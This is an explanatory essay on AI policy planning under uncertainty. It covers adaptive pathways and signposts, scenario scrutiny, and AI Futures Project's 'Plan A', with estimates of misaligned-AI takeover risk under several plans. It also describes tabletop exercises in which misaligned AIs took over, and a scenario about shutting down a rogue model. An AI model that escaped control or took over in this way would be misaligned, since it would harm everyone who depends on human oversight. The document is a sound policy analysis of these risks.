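Water planners have long had to make decisions without reliable probabilities, because no one knows how fast the sea will rise and a barrier can take decades to build. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, gives them a method. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. They then draw something like a metro map, with a line for each measure and a station at each point where they could switch to another. They start with measures that keep useful switches open, choose *signposts* to monitor, and decide in advance at what value of each signpost they will act.

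Suppose a dyke can cope with a 50-centimetre rise, its replacement takes 20 years to build, and the sea will rise by at most 1 centimetre a year. Planners must then start building the replacement once the sea has risen 30 centimetres. That could happen in 30 years or in 60, but they can follow this rule without agreeing on a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for AI. They think planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. They also recommend using different evidence for different policies. For example, governments can adjust workforce policy after they observe job losses, but safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do.

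Timing is harder for AI than for dykes because capabilities have grown exponentially. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of research-like tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019. At that rate, a government that needs two years to prepare must start when AI can complete tasks about a tenth as long as the dangerous ones. If the doubling time is half as long, the government must start when AI can complete tasks less than 1% as long as the dangerous ones, and many people will think the danger is still remote. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says growth now seems to be faster than exponential.

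Signposts for AI are also easier to hide than sea level. Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies hold the best evidence of how far AI is automating AI research, and may not want to share it. A government that relies on this trigger needs access to that evidence first. Sarma and colleagues also accept that on the shortest timelines there may be no time to observe and adjust, and argue for preparing for several scenarios now.

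### Scenario scrutiny

Many AI policy proposals name a goal without describing a path to it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) suggests testing them by having supporters write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the supporters ask what would happen next and whether everyone involved is following their own incentives.

The essay questions the goal of beating China to AGI. It quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would then do with its lead of perhaps a year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell them access or enjoy the economic growth, and these choices lead to very different worlds. The essay also questions how much legal liability for AI companies would help. The prospect of a lawsuit probably won't determine whether OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 when a rival is two months behind. AI Futures Project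 accepts that liability could still help with other dangers, such as criminal misuse.

The best example of backcasting comes from the group's own work. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman AI coder. They realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and changed their present policy priorities to match. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that monitoring devices for data centres would take one or two years to prepare, so work on them would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029.

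AI Futures Project names four drawbacks of describing the future as a story. Readers can't tell which details the writers are sure of or which ones matter, and may argue over trivial points. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can make the writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also rely too heavily on that one story, since vivid detail makes events seem more likely than they are. To counter this last problem, AI Futures Project suggests favouring policies that would also work in many other scenarios.

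The test is more useful for rejecting plans than for choosing between them. AI Futures Project compares it to requiring a blueprint from a builder, who doesn't win the contract just by having one. A skilled writer could probably produce a believable story for a bad policy, and a poor writer might fail to produce one for a good policy. One reader also objected that leaders sometimes act from pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic. The essay allows for such behaviour as long as writers give a reason for it.

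### *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI Futures Project tested its own advice this way in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which describes a policy, Plan A, and its results up to 2040. The six authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they intend the results in the story as predictions of what would happen if governments did.

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how companies declare their AI chips, each country inspects the other's data centres, and new training stops while engineers install monitoring devices. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: go slowly enough to be safe, publish almost all AI research, let companies in many countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. To meet the last principle, each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with American ones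 in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Those AIs then work on alignment until a cautious move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

The authors compare this with other choices the United States could make. The next table gives Lifland's median estimates for the results of attempting each plan from early 2029, followed by the range of odds five of the authors give to each plan happening. All figures come from Hamamoto's summary.

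| Plan | What happens | Misaligned AI doesn't take over | A great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down and verify it | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses the time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
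| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

80,000 Hours puts the odds of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5–20%. This looser description may explain the higher figure. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Some disagreements within the team are as large as the gaps between plans. For example, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Greenblatt (2025) earlier ranked a similar set of plans by takeover risk, from 7% for a ten-year international slowdown to 75% for almost no safety effort.

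Each plan in the table is a path and the columns score the endings, so the table combines the two kinds of representation. It can help someone decide what to campaign for. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of a great future by 0.32 percentage points, while moving it to Plan C+ adds 0.15. On these figures, domestic regulation (Plan C+) is the better cause if it is more than about twice as easy to achieve as Plan A.

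The two causes may be compatible, however, since domestic regulation could lead to an international deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the story had begun with American regulation. China would be more likely to take the United States seriously if the United States had already made sacrifices, and regulation would bring benefits before any negotiation ended. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of suggestions for further work, includes a domestic-first version among the plans that might compete with the original.

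The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends mainly on how long a deal can last. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. The authors expect a complete halt to break down before researchers have learned enough to make AI safe. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could last for decades. In adaptive pathways terms, a deal's expected life is a signpost for switching plans.

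### Criticisms of Plan A

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a failed deal could be worse than none. The world would keep building computing power during the slowdown, so any race that followed would be faster. Larsen estimates that cutting computing power tenfold makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same relation holds in reverse, ten times as much computing power would shorten a one-year explosion to about two months. Davidson adds that companies would have published powerful algorithms that regulators had banned, and a defector could start using them almost at once. More companies and countries would also be able to race.

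This is path dependence, because the race after a failed deal differs from the one the deal interrupted. The deal could still be worth making. Suppose humans have a 25% chance of keeping control with no deal, 90% with a deal that holds and 10% with one that collapses. Making the deal is then the better choice if it has more than about a 19% chance of holding. But Davidson's point shows why the plan needs the data centres to be easy to destroy. Larsen suggests that another version of the plan could rely more on limiting computing power, so that less would be available if the deal failed.

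Other critics doubt the economics. 80,000 Hours describes growth of about 85% a year in the early 2030s, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), the economic writer James Pethokoukis finds this part of the argument weak even if one accepts the claims about technology, and wonders how much the recommendations depend on it. Slower growth would make the story's generous payments to citizens harder to fund, but it would matter less to the case for inspections, which depends on how dangerous the AI systems are.

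Séb Krier objected that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true. Regulators can extend the pause if alignment remains unsolved, and the reversibility rule is meant to limit the damage from mistakes. But one of the plan's principles permanently removes an option, because publishing an algorithm is hard to undo.

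The story format also makes it hard to tell which events are recommendations and which only serve the plot. For example, a reader could easily conclude that AI Futures Project wants superintelligence in 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, says that the intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover to AI "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure. He reports that the group's director presented the plan to him partly as a minimum standard, so that people could ask whether a politician's alternative leads to an outcome at least as good. AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

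The group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two that failed, governments restricted computing power without opening up research, and little alignment work got done. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Such games are good for finding ways a plan could fail, but they can't show how often it would. The person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned, which may determine the ending.

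### Aiming for a good intermediate state

Plan A spends years at a level of AI that isn't meant to be final. Some philosophers think an intermediate state like this is a better target than any final world. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued that people should seek a *sustainable trajectory*, a course of development with good prospects of avoiding existential catastrophe, rather than a state that could continue unchanged. He compared humanity to a rocket in flight. Saving fuel wouldn't keep it safely in place, but burning more might let it escape the Earth's gravity. He also argued that because people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

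In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this target *viatopia*, an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. In a state-transition model, viatopia would be a temporary state with a very high chance of leading to a good absorbing state. The slowdown in the race example is a modest step in this direction, because it has a 65% chance of ending well, compared with 45% for the race.

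The idea could help people who disagree about the final goal. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of imposing their ideal world, which its supporters value at 100 and their opponents at 0. Each group's expected value is then 50. If they could instead reach a state with time to negotiate a compromise that both value at 70, each would do better if the compromise succeeds more than about 71% of the time. Neither group has to accept the other's ideal or settle the details of the compromise in advance.

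One objection to viatopia is that people still need some idea of which futures are near-best to recognise a viatopia, because its definition depends on where a society is heading. MacAskill could answer that features such as low extinction risk and open debate are useful on the way to many different futures. That seems right, but it won't settle cases where those futures require different preparations. A society that might want to preserve human nature and one that might want to replace it would probably disagree early on about which technologies to allow.

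Viatopia also has to last long enough for people to reflect, but not become permanent by accident. A powerful institution that protects it could lock in its own position, while a weak one might let a single faction take over. Alexander adds that delay lets other dangers accumulate, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, which covers the essays that led to this proposal, reports that MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his approach. It is much less clear how to make a surviving civilisation excellent than how to help civilisation survive.

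### Experiments on scenario exercises

Researchers have tested whether working with scenarios changes people's decisions, mostly in business and planning. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students on *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as a gain rather than a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved the study's measure of decision quality compared with traditional planning tools. But the students were working on an exercise, so their decisions had no real-world outcomes by which to judge them.

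Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied practising experts in transport planning, who judged long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. The exercise didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. They tended to view an investment more favourably if it did well in a scenario and less favourably if it did badly. After working with several scenarios, they also leaned towards more flexible investments.

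Whether this was an improvement depends on the price of flexibility. In the example of the company and its new model, keeping the choice open is worth 16, so paying 20 for it would be a mistake. Transport investments take decades to pay off, so the researchers couldn't wait to see which judgements were right. The experts' response to each scenario is also a reason for caution, because whoever writes the scenarios can influence which investments look good. Neither experiment compared people who had a list of outcomes with people who had a tree of paths.
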